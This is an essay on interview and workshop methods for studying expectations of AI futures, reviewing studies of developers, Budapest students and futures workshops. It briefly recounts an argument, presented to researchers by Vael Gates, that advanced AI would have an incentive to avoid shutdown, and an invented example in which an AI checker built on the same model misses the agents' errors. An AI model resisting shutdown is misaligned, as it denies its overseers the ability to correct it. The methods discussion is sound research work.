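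The most common reason for release, given in ten transcripts, was money, since companies have to show revenue to their investors. Seven participants expected governments to intervene, and Participant 4 thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself. Others mentioned companies with a culture of openness, customers who know of uses that the developers don't, and the difficulty of keeping secrets when employees change jobs.

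Participant 18 said a company would train a large model, keep it in-house, and use it to train cheaper models for the public, a process called distillation. This answer doesn't fit either option, internal or public. If it is right, an interviewer would learn more by asking instead how long a company would use a model before selling a version of it, and how much weaker that version would be.

### Evidence and red lines

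When Field and colleagues asked for milestones, participants mentioned coding ability most often, eight times. Five mentions were of what the interviewers call existence proofs, single demonstrations that a system can do something, even if not yet reliably. Participant 25 suggested an AI system that trains a model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, with very little human help. Participant 17 wanted an AI system to propose a new way of refining models after initial training and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. Participant 6 would take notice if researchers could no longer understand how a model works at all.

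Some of these milestones would be stronger evidence than others. An AI system could write Participant 12's 10,000 lines of correct code without having an original research idea. Participant 17's milestone is much closer to what was predicted, but a company that met it might not tell anyone. Participant 24, a forecasting researcher, suggested watching for companies that keep very advanced systems internal, but outsiders would struggle to observe that too.

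Every milestone in the published list is a sign that acceleration is coming, probably because the question asked what might indicate a rapid acceleration. Sceptics could answer by naming evidence that would convince them, but believers had less reason to say what would change their minds. An interviewer can correct this by asking believers what they would expect to see within a year if they were wrong. Someone who relies on METR's time horizons might answer that the horizons would stop growing.

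Many participants found it difficult to turn a milestone into a rule when asked about red lines. Participant 24 said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. For example, a score on a particular coding test is easy to check, but a system could reach it without being dangerous. Participant 5 thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Participant 10 worried that a limit might come too early and block useful work, or too late to help. Participant 8, who used to work at a frontier company, compared a red line to the stupidest possible supervisor, but also the most trustworthy, because everyone can see the rule.

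Participants were split on whether red lines are a good idea. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and often said so without being asked. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures. That may be true, but the results section supports a count of only five.

### What a supplied scenario adds

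Owen mostly let participants describe their own futures, as did Field and colleagues. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) instead reports interviews in which everyone considered the same scenario. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each as capable as the original and 30 times as fast. This would multiply the company's mental labour by 900. In the scenario, compute for experiments keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on additional compute of their own.

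Each participant first picked a real project of at least a month and estimated how long it would have taken under these conditions. They then estimated how long the company would take to make the AI progress that would normally take three, ten or 30 years. Some answered for other periods. The speed-up is the normal time divided by the estimated time.

| Researcher | 3 years of progress | 10 years of progress | Other periods |
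|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times faster | 2 to 2.5 times | 3 times (30 years) |
| 2 | | | 3.3 times (5 years) |
| 3 | | | 20 times (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times | |
| 5 | 3 times | 5 to 10 times | |

Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to shrink over time, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow. Because the scenario was fixed, these differences can't come from different ideas of when automation will happen or how capable the systems will be. One participant argued that the company would use up the easy improvements and then need more compute, which would shrink the speed-up. Another expected a breakthrough within three to ten years, which could make it grow. Forethought doesn't say which researcher made which argument.

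All the estimates are far below 900, mainly because experiments take time to run. If waiting for experiments takes up 40 per cent of a project's time (an invented figure), doing everything else instantly makes the project only 2.5 times faster (1 ÷ 0.4). Anyone who expects a tenfold speed-up must think the copies could also cut the waiting to a tenth of the project's original length, by running fewer or smaller experiments. The interviewer can then ask how the copies would do that.

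The scenario also pushed participants towards naming compute as the bottleneck. Labour increased 900-fold while compute for experiments only followed its usual trend, which made a compute bottleneck almost inevitable, and most of the five participants predicted one. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, which did not fix the supply of labour or compute, fewer than half mentioned a compute bottleneck. Forethought's finding is therefore better evidence about that scenario than about what will limit real companies.

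When participants mentioned compute, the interviewers read out possible ways around a compute limit that the participant had not already raised. Estimates of the gain from sharing resources better between teams and projects ranged from 5 per cent to 100-fold, which suggests that some participants gave a number when prompted despite having little basis for one. Some of the most useful remarks were objections to the scenario. One participant said that real AI systems would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and several thought that a company with so much spare labour would use it to get more compute.

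Field and colleagues also gave participants a scenario, *AI 2027*, but only after asking how they expected AI to accelerate research and what this would look like. That was the right order, but the scenario could still have influenced later answers about feedback loops, intelligence explosions and milestones. Field and colleagues don't report how many participants had already read *AI 2027*. If each transcript marked where a scenario came up, readers could compare what people said before and after.

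### Interviews that change beliefs

An interviewer who explains an argument may also persuade people of it. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, 92 of them found through submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, another large conference, and five through recommendations. Before asking whether and when AI with the general abilities of a person would arrive, Gates described a decade of rapid progress and the money and talent flowing into the field. Gates then presented two arguments for risk, one that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and the other that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut down.

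Thirty participants said at some point that such AI would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Gates's team checked four of these nine and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests a change of mind. The share of the 97 participants who said "never" is 31 per cent with the nine included and 22 per cent without them.

Gates later began asking participants whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 of 58 (41 per cent) said yes. The share among all 97 participants was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. It would be 25 per cent if none of the other 39 had. Five to six months afterwards, 51 per cent of follow-up respondents reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said the interview had led them to do something new at work.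 Some of these answers may reflect politeness towards an interviewer they had liked, but the effect is still large for one conversation.

Whether persuasion spoils the data depends on what the data are for. To study how researchers respond to an argument, an interviewer has to present it and record their objections. But only answers given before the argument can show what the researchers already believed. The problem is worst in a study that interviews the same people again, because they have heard a case for risk that many of their colleagues haven't. If they have grown more worried, the earlier interview may be the cause.

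Interviewers can reduce their influence on participants' answers by asking them to write down their main expectations beforehand, leaving arguments until the end, and presenting the best objection along with each argument. In later waves, they can add people who haven't been interviewed before. They can also measure the effect of the arguments by presenting them to a randomly chosen half of the participants, although this takes more people than most interview studies have. Suppose that 23 of 50 people who heard the arguments expressed serious concern, compared with 15 of 50 who didn't hear them. The difference is 16 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to 35, so the arguments might have had no effect.

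An interview can influence participants even if the interviewer presents no arguments. For *The Optimistic Blindspot*, Horváth interviewed 27 AI specialists in Hungary between March and July 2021 about the future of work by 2050. The interviews began with work in general and turned to AI only in the second part. Horváth left ethics until late to see whether participants would bring it up, and they hardly did. Almost a third said they had never thought about what the best outcome would be. Although Horváth had only asked questions, by the end participants were saying that their workplaces needed more philosophical thinking and that they missed the discussions they had at university. An interviewer who had opened with ethics would not have learned how little these specialists had it on their minds when they arrived.

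### Developers elsewhere, and the split between companies and universities

Horváth's participants expected slow change. They thought that AI would mostly assist people in 2050, that robots threatened more jobs than AI did, and that companies were attaching the word "AI" to ordinary products to raise money. They were mostly optimistic about the effects. Almost all said that developers had no real power over how others used their work, and one compared himself to a maker of Swiss knives. They may have been right about their own lack of power, since the Hungarian offices of the big technology companies are mostly subsidiaries with little say over what the company develops. Their expectation of slow change is therefore also weak evidence of what headquarters was planning.

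Hautala and Ahlqvist interviewed 26 practitioners in 2019, 14 in Finland and 12 in Singapore, and found both hype and doubt. All but one thought AI would eventually match human intelligence, but they estimated that this would take anywhere from 15 to 300 years, and they had different ideas of what it would mean. Many described their products as AI because customers and funders wanted to hear the word. One Finnish coder admitted that it was "only AI in the PowerPoint" and machine learning in practice. Some also spent time persuading customers that a simpler program would solve their problem. The practitioners' sales material alone would therefore have been a poor guide to what they believed.

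The coders were less certain about the technology than the managers and founders who applied it, which fits Brown and Michael's "certainty trough". In the 2025 interviews, however, the frontier developers were the more confident group. One study compares coders with managers and the other compares companies with universities, but the contrast still makes it hard to argue that working closely with AI generally makes people confident. A coder in Finland who spends 80 or 90 per cent of the time cleaning data sees the technology's failures up close, while a frontier developer has watched several generations of models improve.

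The people Field and colleagues interviewed described two very different workplaces. Every interviewee at a frontier company reported regular discussions of self-improving AI, and Participant 6 said that leaders raised the subject themselves. Participant 17 doubted that most AI researchers even think about it. Participant 13 said that academics who don't criticise seem not to know enough, but this professor also saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. Participants with contacts in China and Europe reported widespread scepticism there too, but these are second-hand impressions from a few people.

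Closeness to the evidence, financial incentives and selection could each produce this split, and the views of people who change jobs could help distinguish them. If frontier developers are confident because of what they have seen, academics who join a company should become more confident once they see its internal results, and stay more confident for some time after leaving. If incentives explain it, developers' confidence should fall when they no longer have a salary or shares to protect. If people who are already confident choose to work at these companies, their views should be much the same before and after they join. The four former frontier employees had mixed views on how clear the path is, which fits any of these explanations, and nobody had recorded what they thought before they joined or while they worked there.

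An interviewer can partly avoid this problem by asking what a developer has seen before asking what they conclude from it. When Participant 10 dismissed the old objections as false, the interviewer could have asked which objections they meant, in what year people had raised them, and which result had refuted them. Outsiders could then have checked at least some of the answers.

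## Interviewing users and the public

Unlike developers, most users and members of the public have no research results to draw on, and much of what they know about advanced AI comes from films. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) report that one student in Budapest described a distant future made bad by AI as "Like the Matrix!", referring to the 1999 film in which machines keep people captive in a simulated world. She later said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* were the first things that came to mind, and that on reflection she didn't think it would happen like that.

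The interviewee first described a future she imagined, and only her later remark revealed what she expected. Interviewers who want to know what laypeople expect therefore need a way to get beyond the first future people imagine.

### Textor's three futures

Robert Textor, an anthropologist at Stanford University, first used such a procedure in 1977. In *A Handbook on Ethnographic Futures Research*, Textor (1980) describes it as ethnography (the study of a culture, largely through its own members) adapted to research on the future. In his introduction to *The World Ahead* (2005), a collection of Margaret Mead's writings, Textor wrote that the aim of such work is to discover what members of a society want and fear, and what they would do or give up to get what they want. Candy and Kornet (2019), in *Turning Foresight Inside Out*, quote his advice to ask people what changes they want, fear and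 expect, rather than simply what they believe will happen.

In *Perceptions of Extension's Desirable Future and the Role of IT*, Mitchell and Gillis (2006) interviewed six leaders of Washington State Extension about how information technology would affect its work by 2020. Extension brings a university's teaching and advice to local communities. The interviews averaged two and a half hours.

In each interview, the leaders first looked back 15 years, to when the World Wide Web was new, and named the forces that had produced the present. This gives people practice explaining change with facts they already know before they have to explain changes that haven't happened. It also reminds them how much can change in 15 years.

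The leaders then imagined 100 possible futures, ranked from the one they feared most at position 1 to the one they wanted most at position 100. They described position 85 as the optimistic future and position 15 as the pessimistic one. The ranking reflects how much a person wants each future, not how likely it is. Using positions 85 and 15 instead of the extremes is meant to keep the descriptions realistic, since it leaves room for 15 better futures and 14 worse ones.

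The rule should filter out most film plots, but it can also exclude human extinction, the outcome some AI developers worry about most. Someone who thinks that five of the 100 futures end in extinction will never describe one of them, because position 15 lies above all five. An interviewer who wants to hear about these futures should ask for position 1 separately, after the other descriptions.

Next, the leaders described the future they thought most likely and compared it with the optimistic and pessimistic ones. People with the same hopes and fears can give different answers here, since one may expect something close to the pessimistic future and another something in between. Finally, the leaders explained what people could do before 2020 to make the optimistic future more likely. The combined results contain at least one clear mechanism, in which a shortage of money could push the service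 towards private interests, local people would then lose trust in it, and that would leave it with even less money.

After the interview, each leader reviewed a summary and could correct or revise it. This kind of check catches some cases where an interviewer quotes someone accurately but misunderstands them. It also lets people make themselves sound more consistent than they were, so the researcher should keep both the original and the revised summary.

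Textor's method aims for anticipation, which he describes as a "soft" prediction that is approximate, open to correction and usually about the next five to 25 years. The Institute for the Future, where researchers still use his method, concedes in its obituary of him that asking individuals about the future reveals a lot of bias and isn't the best way to predict events. It finds the answers useful for what they show about people's values and their ideas of how change happens. The Extension interviews fit this description. The seven barriers to a good 2020 that Mitchell and Gillis list include attachment to the past and lack of university support, but not a pandemic.

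Later researchers have added to the procedure. Candy and Kornet describe how the designer Maggie Greyson asks volunteers for an unexpected future after the positive, negative and expected ones. Kornet interviewed environmental activists who lived near polluting industry, then built and exhibited objects from the futures they hoped for and feared. Some of the activists came to the exhibition and responded, which gave them another chance to correct her.

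### Sixty students in Budapest

Textor wanted to keep science fiction out of the interview, but Vicsek and Pinter allowed it so that they could see how people use it. They report interviews with 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and none worked in IT. Fifteen liked science fiction and 45 did not.

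The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and were about the future 50 to 100 years ahead. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a negative and a positive future involving AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part, they asked what the students actually expected. Vicsek and Pinter could then compare the futures each student imagined with the one that student expected. They could also compare which future students said was easier to imagine with how fully they had described each one.

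Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. The eight who said it had not influenced them were about as likely to mention it unprompted (seven of eight, or 88 per cent) as the other students (43 of 52, or 83 per cent).

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who feel unaffected by science fiction may still draw on it. They may be right, but mentioning a film doesn't prove that it shaped the speaker's view. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand, trusting the interviewer to know the plot. One student worried that people would have nothing useful to do and would sit at home all day "like in WALL-E", an animated film in which machines look after humans. She could have had that worry anyway and mentioned the film only to save time. People also mention films to disagree with them. A few students had become more positive about AI because they found the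 films too negative.

The students easily imagined vivid negative futures, with uprisings, machine dictatorships and humans nobody needed any more. One pictured a civil war with robots, everything in flames and the survivors living in smaller civilisations. He thought he had probably got this from a film but couldn't remember which. Another said *Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it.

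The descriptions of positive futures were mostly short and vague. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer, but didn't describe how. The most common theme was an easier life, with robots that cook and clean or a house that obeys spoken commands. Some students described a good future in detail, but only a few mentioned a film that showed one.

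Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". The gap is also one of time, since the students placed their worst futures 100 to 200 years away, while their good futures looked much like the present with better appliances. The students were asked about the next 50 to 100 years in both cases, so the question alone can't explain this.

The students expected a much milder future than the worst they could imagine. They described the films' disasters most vividly but thought them improbable, at least in such extreme forms. They thought futures in which robots make daily life easier were more achievable. Most thought that science fiction exaggerates a real problem, while only six called it entirely unrealistic and only two called it highly realistic.

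Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may also dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot. A student who is afraid of losing control of AI systems but doesn't want to sound silly may talk about misinformation instead.

### Do people lack stories?

Vicsek and Pinter conclude that the students wanted to imagine better futures but lacked stories to build them from. They include this cause in their definition of the imagination gap, which they describe as arising from the dystopian stories in circulation. However, the interviews are much stronger evidence for the difference in detail than for this explanation of it.

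The best evidence for the explanation comes from the students. More than half said that the negative future was easier to talk about, and they generally said this was because there are more such stories. But Vicsek and Pinter doubt the eight students who said that films hadn't influenced them. If people can't tell whether films have influenced them, they may also be unable to tell why one future is easier to imagine.

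The wording of the question may have contributed. In the only exchange that Vicsek and Pinter print with its question, the interviewer asks for "a very negative future to which robots and artificial intelligence contribute". The phrase "very negative" encourages extreme answers, and the word "robots" reminds people of films. Vicsek and Pinter don't print the question about positive futures. Even if it had the same form, the word "robots" could have helped students imagine only the negative future, because, as one student put it, four out of five robot films are about robots taking control. An interviewer could test this by asking half the participants about "robots and AI" and the other half about "computer programs that can do office work", and by varying which future comes first.

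Stories also need conflict, as two students pointed out. One said that a future in which everyone is happy offers less potential for drama. Some students took their good futures from the opening scenes of films, before anything goes wrong. The need for conflict could explain why good futures are scarce in films, which would support Vicsek and Pinter. But it could also affect the interview directly, because a war gives a person a sequence of events to recount, whereas good healthcare is only a state of affairs. Asking students what people still argue about in the good future would give them a story to tell. If their descriptions then became as rich as the negative ones, that would suggest that the interview question had limited them more than the lack of good futures in films.

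A bad future is also easier to specify than a good one. Suppose a good future with AI requires ten things to go well, including work, privacy and health. One failure is enough for a bad future, so a student with time to describe two things can finish a bad future but only a fifth of a good one. To separate this effect from the influence of films, an interviewer could ask the same people to describe good and bad futures of the pension system, which hardly any films are about. If their bad futures are also much more detailed for pensions, films can't be the main cause of the difference.

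Some of the students may have had modest wishes. A student who wants a robot to do the washing-up but is otherwise happy with life has given a complete answer. Vicsek and Pinter treat visions that stay close to the present as a symptom of missing stories, but an interviewer would have to ask "What else would you want to be different?" to find out whether a student had more modest wishes or missing stories.

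The separate questions count against the idea that the students described dark futures because they expected them. The cause is otherwise still uncertain, and the right remedy depends on it. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group describes a future it wants and works back to the steps that would lead to it. That should help people who have had too little time or structure to work out a good future, but people with modest wishes don't need it. One possible cause, a lack of stories about good futures, would be fairly easy to test. Before asking participants to describe a good future, an interviewer could give a randomly chosen half of them a one-page story set in one. If a lack of stories is the problem, that half should give more detail, including details that weren't in the story.

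### Finishing a story

In story completion, the researcher supplies an opening and the participant writes what happens next. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops that used this method to explore AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for people. The workshops had eight and six participants, including legal experts, students, priests, journalists and retirees.

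The opening was "I woke up this morning and something awful had happened with the AI agent", or the same sentence with "extraordinary" in place of "awful". The next sentence began "It had", and the participant continued from there.

These few words limit the stories people are likely to tell. The change happens overnight, so a story about people slowly forgetting how to do their jobs hardly fits. "It had" makes the agent responsible, so the company that sold it or the manager who relied on it will tend to stay in the background. "Extraordinary" can also describe a disaster, so a researcher who wanted to compare good and bad futures would do better to contrast "awful" with "wonderful". Starting with "Looking back over the past ten years" could allow for slow change.

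The participants had also heard a short introduction to AI, with good and bad examples and some possible consequences. Schneiders and colleagues wanted the law student and the retiree to start from the same understanding, but they admit that researchers from a computer science department aren't objective and may have influenced the participants. They recommend that researchers be aware of their own biases. Collecting one story before the introduction and one after it would be more reliable.

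After the stories, participants built rough models of agents from Lego, Play-Doh and office supplies, and described the good and harm these agents might do to a community. The two workshops produced 14 models. In a third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, AI research and elsewhere placed the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and judged whether they would work. The specialists were adding their expectations to futures that laypeople had imagined. But each workshop had new participants, so the inventors couldn't say whether the specialists had understood their models, whereas Textor's interviewees could correct the summary.

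The opening in these workshops was in the first person, but a researcher can also write one about someone else, such as "Eva, a bookkeeper, came to work and found that the AI agent had". Suppose a participant continues that it had paid every invoice twice, that Eva rang the bank, and that the bank's own agent had already approved the payments. The participant has assumed that companies will let agents spend money, that nobody will check the payments beforehand, and that the second agent won't catch the first one's mistake. If asked directly about AI in accounting, the participant might have said only "errors".

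A story about someone else also lets people write about behaviour they wouldn't admit to. One of the Budapest students said she couldn't imagine AI triggering an emotional connection in her. In a story about a lonely neighbour, she might have described such an attachment in detail. That would show she could imagine it happening to others, but not that she had been wrong about herself.

However, a story on its own is evidence only of what the writer can imagine. It reveals less than an answer to a direct question about how likely the writer thinks the events are and whether the writer cares about them. Eva's double payments may reflect a real worry, or the participant may have needed something to go wrong by the second sentence. The researcher can find out by asking afterwards which parts the writer thinks could really happen, which were added for the plot, and whether the writer would act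 as Eva did.

### From a worry to its mechanism

The following interview guide uses Textor's look back and corrected summary, and separates imagined futures from expectations, as Vicsek and Pinter did. It takes about 45 minutes, and participants need no introduction to AI. The interviewer shouldn't mention robots or films unless the participant does.

1. "When did you last use or come across something you would call AI, and what happened?" The answer shows what the person means by AI. Several of the students in 2021–22 had used only assistants such as Siri, and didn't count those as real AI. People who have never used AI can describe something they have seen or heard about.

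2. "What has changed most in your work or at home over the past 15 years, and what caused it?" This is Textor's look back. It also shows how the person explains change when the facts are familiar, which helps the interviewer interpret vaguer answers later.

3. "What, if anything, worries you about where AI is going?" The words "if anything" make it easy to say that nothing does. If the person names a film, the interviewer asks which part of it could happen in real life.

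4. "Suppose that it has happened. Who has it happened to, and how is an ordinary day different for them?" A worry such as "losing control" could mean almost anything until it happens to a particular person in a particular place.

5. "What would have to happen just before that? And before that?" The interviewer repeats the question until the person reaches something that already exists. The result is a mechanism, and if a step is missing, both of them will notice.

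6. "At which of those steps could somebody stop it, and who?" The answer shows where the person thinks power lies, and whether they see themselves as having any. It serves the same purpose as Textor's question about making the optimistic future more probable.

7. "Do you think this will happen in the next ten years? If not, what do you think will happen instead?" Until now the person has only had to imagine. Asking about likelihood earlier might lead people to drop a worry before explaining it.

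8. "This is what I have understood. What have I got wrong?" The interviewer reads back the steps in order, since the order is the easiest thing to get wrong, and notes every correction.

To study hopes, the interviewer can repeat questions 3 to 7, replacing "worry about" with "hope for" and changing question 6 to ask who could make each step happen. Half of the participants should start with the hope questions, in case people give shorter answers to whichever set comes second.

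In an invented example, a retired bus driver tells an interviewer that he worries about "Terminator stuff". He doesn't expect killer robots, but he thinks people could become unable to manage without the machine. He pictures his old depot on a winter morning when no buses leave. Working backwards, he explains that the company bought an AI system to draw up the rotas and dismissed the two people who used to do it by hand, and after a few years nobody remembered how. The company could have prevented this by keeping one of them on. He thinks something like this is quite likely within ten years. When the interviewer sums this up as AI taking over the depot, he objects that it hasn't taken over anything, and that nobody is left who knows the job. A researcher can now ask bus companies whether they still employ anyone who could draw up a rota without the software.

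## Group exercises for wanted futures and for failures

The retired bus driver could describe a winter morning when no buses leave, but he could only guess why his company had dismissed the people who drew up the rotas. A group that also included a manager and a former rota clerk could correct his account and add steps he didn't know about. But people in a group hear one another before they answer. If eight of them agree at the end of a workshop, they may have reached the same view separately, or seven may just not have objected to what the first speaker said.

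### Starting from a wanted future

The future workshop, which Jungk and Müllert developed for citizens, has three phases. In the criticism phase, participants write down what is wrong at present, one complaint to a card, then sort the cards by subject and vote on which matter most. In the fantasy phase, they describe a world without these problems, ignoring money, law and who is in charge, and the facilitator allows no objections. In the implementation phase, the group picks its favourite ideas, asks what stands in the way, and agrees on who will do what first.

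Suppose a group of medical secretaries complains about the hours they spend correcting letters drafted by an AI system. In the fantasy phase, they imagine that the hospital pays only for letters that need no correction. In the implementation phase, they decide to count their corrections for a month, so that the hospital has verifiable figures when it next negotiates with the supplier.

Relying on complaints also limits the workshop, because people seldom complain about something that hasn't happened yet. The method therefore works better for AI systems that people already use than for advanced AI. A group that runs out of time misses the implementation phase and is left with only complaints and wishes.

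Backcasting also starts from a wanted future, but the group gives that future a date and works back to the present in stages of several years. The result should be a path to that future, in which somebody does something at each stage that makes the next one possible. The exercise goes wrong when each stage is only a weaker version of the goal. For example, if AI is fair in 2060, fairer than before in 2050 and starting to become fair in 2040, the group has not learned how to make it fair.

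### Sixteen experts in Hungary

Köves, Feher and colleagues (2024) ran a backcasting exercise in Hungary in the summer of 2022 and report it in *Entangled AI*. Vicsek, one of the colleagues, also co-wrote the study of the Budapest students.

The panel had 16 members, including AI developers from the energy and car industries, a lawyer, an ecological economist, a specialist in medical AI and a journalist. Nine worked at least partly in academia. Fifteen were men and all 16 were White, which Köves and colleagues say reflects who develops AI in Hungary.

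On the first day, the participants moved between groups and wrote headlines from an ideal future, on themes the researchers had chosen. The researchers combined the headlines into a single vision, which the participants reviewed before the second day. Small groups then set goals for 2060 in four areas and worked out the steps that would support them in 2050, 2040 and 2025. The panel spent about six hours on the vision and four on the steps. The researchers spent another ten hours drawing a map of causes and effects from what the panel had said.

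In the panel's ideal future, AI serves people's well-being, social justice and the natural world. Humans oversee its development, anyone can see and use the code, ownership is spread widely, and profit matters less than it does now. The panel also thought AI would reflect its users' values, so a society that uses AI to seek profit would get AI that finds new ways to make profit. Köves and colleagues call this vision "entangled AI", a phrase the participants never used, after the physics term for particles whose states depend on each other even at a distance.

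The published results of the exercise are mostly values. Köves and colleagues list preconditions for the vision, including respect for the planet's limits, human control, open source code, public participation, and rewards for useful work that nobody pays for today, but they don't say who would bring these about. For example, most participants agreed that the profit motive has to weaken. On a path to 2060, that might happen through taxes, public ownership or a change in what customers want, and somebody would have to start it against the wishes of companies that would lose money.

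The map does contain some mechanisms. In one, people come to trust an AI system when they can see how it works and who made it, and they then support policies that help AI spread. A survey could test this and might find the opposite, because people who learn how a system works may also learn how often it fails.

Köves and colleagues wrote the article partly to help policymakers, but it doesn't list the steps the groups wrote for 2050, 2040 and 2025. The steps for 2025 would be especially useful now, because readers could check whether anyone took them. In their final reflections, the participants themselves remarked that they had talked about society, the economy and ethics, but not about technology as such.

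Köves and colleagues also class most of the panel as pragmatists, who think AI poses no danger if there is adequate regulation, rather than as optimists or pessimists. The exercise is poor evidence for this, because the researchers asked for an ideal future, which left pessimists little room to express their pessimism. They see backcasting's avoidance of pessimistic and extreme outcomes as a strength, but it is also a reason to ask experts separately what they expect.

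### A workshop that didn't seek agreement

A mostly US-based group later produced a very similar vision. For *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a workshop on openness, meaning how far AI developers let others see, use and change their models, data and code. Seventy-five people registered, 55 per cent from universities, 20 per cent from civil society and 15 per cent from industry.

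After a day of talks, the participants worked in groups of seven to nine. They first imagined the world they would like to live in ten years later, then listed actions that would help bring it about and, finally, questions for researchers. Like the Hungarian panel, they wanted social justice, democratic control of AI, personal autonomy and a healthy environment.

The two groups, though in different countries, agreed on a lot, but hardly anyone would ask for an unjust future with a ruined environment, so their agreement is little evidence of what either group would give up to get its vision. The proposed actions are more informative. One group in the openness workshop wrote that openness "is not voluntary; it is compulsory", and also that systems should be closed when necessary to protect marginalised communities. Elsewhere, one proposal would protect developers of open systems from legal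 penalties, while another would hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen.

Smith and colleagues identify four such tensions:

- whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to something else;
- whether releasing more models is enough, or people also need help to use them;
- whether openness should be compulsory or depend on the circumstances;
- whether openness spreads power by itself, or only if the right people build and govern the systems.

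They decided not to seek consensus because discussions that aim for it can suppress minority views. They also write that they initially expected the visions to converge, so it isn't clear how much disagreement they had planned for. A push for a joint statement would probably have left the vision intact but removed the contradictions, which are the workshop's most useful result.

It is harder to tell how deep the disagreements went. Smith and colleagues inferred most of them from proposals that can't easily coexist, not from arguments between participants. They also don't report how many people supported each proposal, so a contradiction between two cards could reflect an evenly divided group or one person's afterthought. The researcher who led the analysis had also helped to lead the workshop.

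A deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, is designed to measure such a split. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public, have them fill in a questionnaire, and give them balanced briefing material. Participants discuss the subject in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and fill in the same questionnaire again. A control group answers both times without joining the discussion.

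Suppose a poll asks 200 participants and 200 controls, before and after the participants' discussion, whether the law should force AI companies to publish their models. Support rises from 50 to 62 per cent among participants and from 50 to 54 per cent among controls, perhaps because of something in the news. The discussion then accounts for about 8 of the 12 points. The 12-point rise is a net gain of 24 participants, which could mean that 24 came round to the idea, or that 44 did and 20 others turned against it. The organisers should publish how many people changed their minds in each direction, because 64 changes of mind suggest much less settled opinion than 24.

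A deliberative poll can measure opinion only on proposals that are already written, and its organisers might not think to ask whether protecting marginalised groups should take priority over openness. Participants in an open workshop are more likely to raise that question, and a poll can then show how many people take each side after hearing the arguments. Neither method shows what would happen if a government passed a law giving that protection priority.

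### From a change to its failure point

In a futures wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn devised in the early 1970s, a group maps the consequences of a change, wanted or not. The group writes the change in the middle of a sheet of paper and its direct consequences in a ring around it. Participants then write what would follow from each of those consequences in a second ring, and repeat the step for a third. With four consequences for every item, the rings would hold 4, 16 and 64 entries, so most groups have to choose which branches to follow.

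In this invented example, a company lets AI agents do most of its research. The table shows four branches of the wheel, with one consequence in each ring.

| First-order effect | Second-order effect | Third-order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write more reports than people can check | The company uses a second AI system to check them | Mistakes that both systems overlook get into the next model |
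| The company hires fewer junior researchers | After some years, few employees have run an experiment themselves | Nobody can repeat a surprising result by hand |
| Agents run far more experiments | Employees have to wait for computing power | The company stops testing ideas that the agents rate poorly |
| Each result costs less | Competitors also switch to agents | Managers cut checks to keep up |

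The wheel shows what might follow from what, but not why. To find out, the group can turn one branch into a causal chain and say at each step who does what. For the first branch, the chain might look like this:

1. The agents write 400 reports a week, and the ten researchers who review them can properly check only 100.
2. The head of research doesn't want 300 unread reports piling up every week, so she has a second AI system check them all and send people only the doubtful ones.
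3. The second system uses the same underlying model as the agents and overlooks one of their habitual mistakes, which is to test a method on data they have already used to develop it.
4. The reviewers receive few doubtful reports, conclude that the agents have become reliable, and move to other work.
5. The company uses a method that doesn't work in its next model.

The process fails at step 3, when the check stops being independent. Until then, the company has only a backlog. It could avoid the failure by using a checking system that makes different mistakes, or by leaving more of the checking to people.

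The group also needs an early sign of the problem. The number of doubtful reports is a poor sign because it falls both when the agents improve and when the second system misses their mistakes. Researchers could instead redo 20 reports each week, chosen at random from those the second system passed. If 5 per cent of the passed reports contain the mistake and the researchers always recognise it, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding it in the first week (1 − 0.95²⁰) and a 98 per cent chance within four weeks. This works only while the company still employs people who can redo the research, which is the problem in the second branch of the wheel.

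The lines on a futures wheel make each consequence look certain. If the group gives each of the four links in a five-step chain a 70 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the chance that step 1 leads all the way to step 5 is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Groups also tend to follow bad consequences with worse ones. The facilitator can interrupt this by asking at each step what might prevent the next.

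A group can also ask why the chain seemed natural to it. Causal layered analysis, which the futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah introduced in the 1990s, sorts the explanation into four layers. The top layer is the litany, the problem as people usually state it, here that agents write more than anyone can check. The second layer is the social and economic causes, such as bonuses based on the number of results. The third is the worldview behind those causes, perhaps that research is a product and slow reading is inefficient. The bottom layer is a myth or metaphor, here the laboratory as a factory.

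The group then replaces the metaphor and works back up. If the laboratory were a teaching hospital, research would be a skill people have to practise under supervision. The company might then reserve some experiments for junior staff and pay bonuses for finding errors, two ideas that did not come up in the wheel.

The lower layers are difficult to check. One facilitator may conclude that the group's underlying metaphor is a factory and another that it is a race, and nothing the participants say will settle which is right. The metaphor is therefore better evidence about the group, or about the facilitator, than about the company. An outsider could check a claim from the second layer, such as what the company pays bonuses for.

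### The premortem

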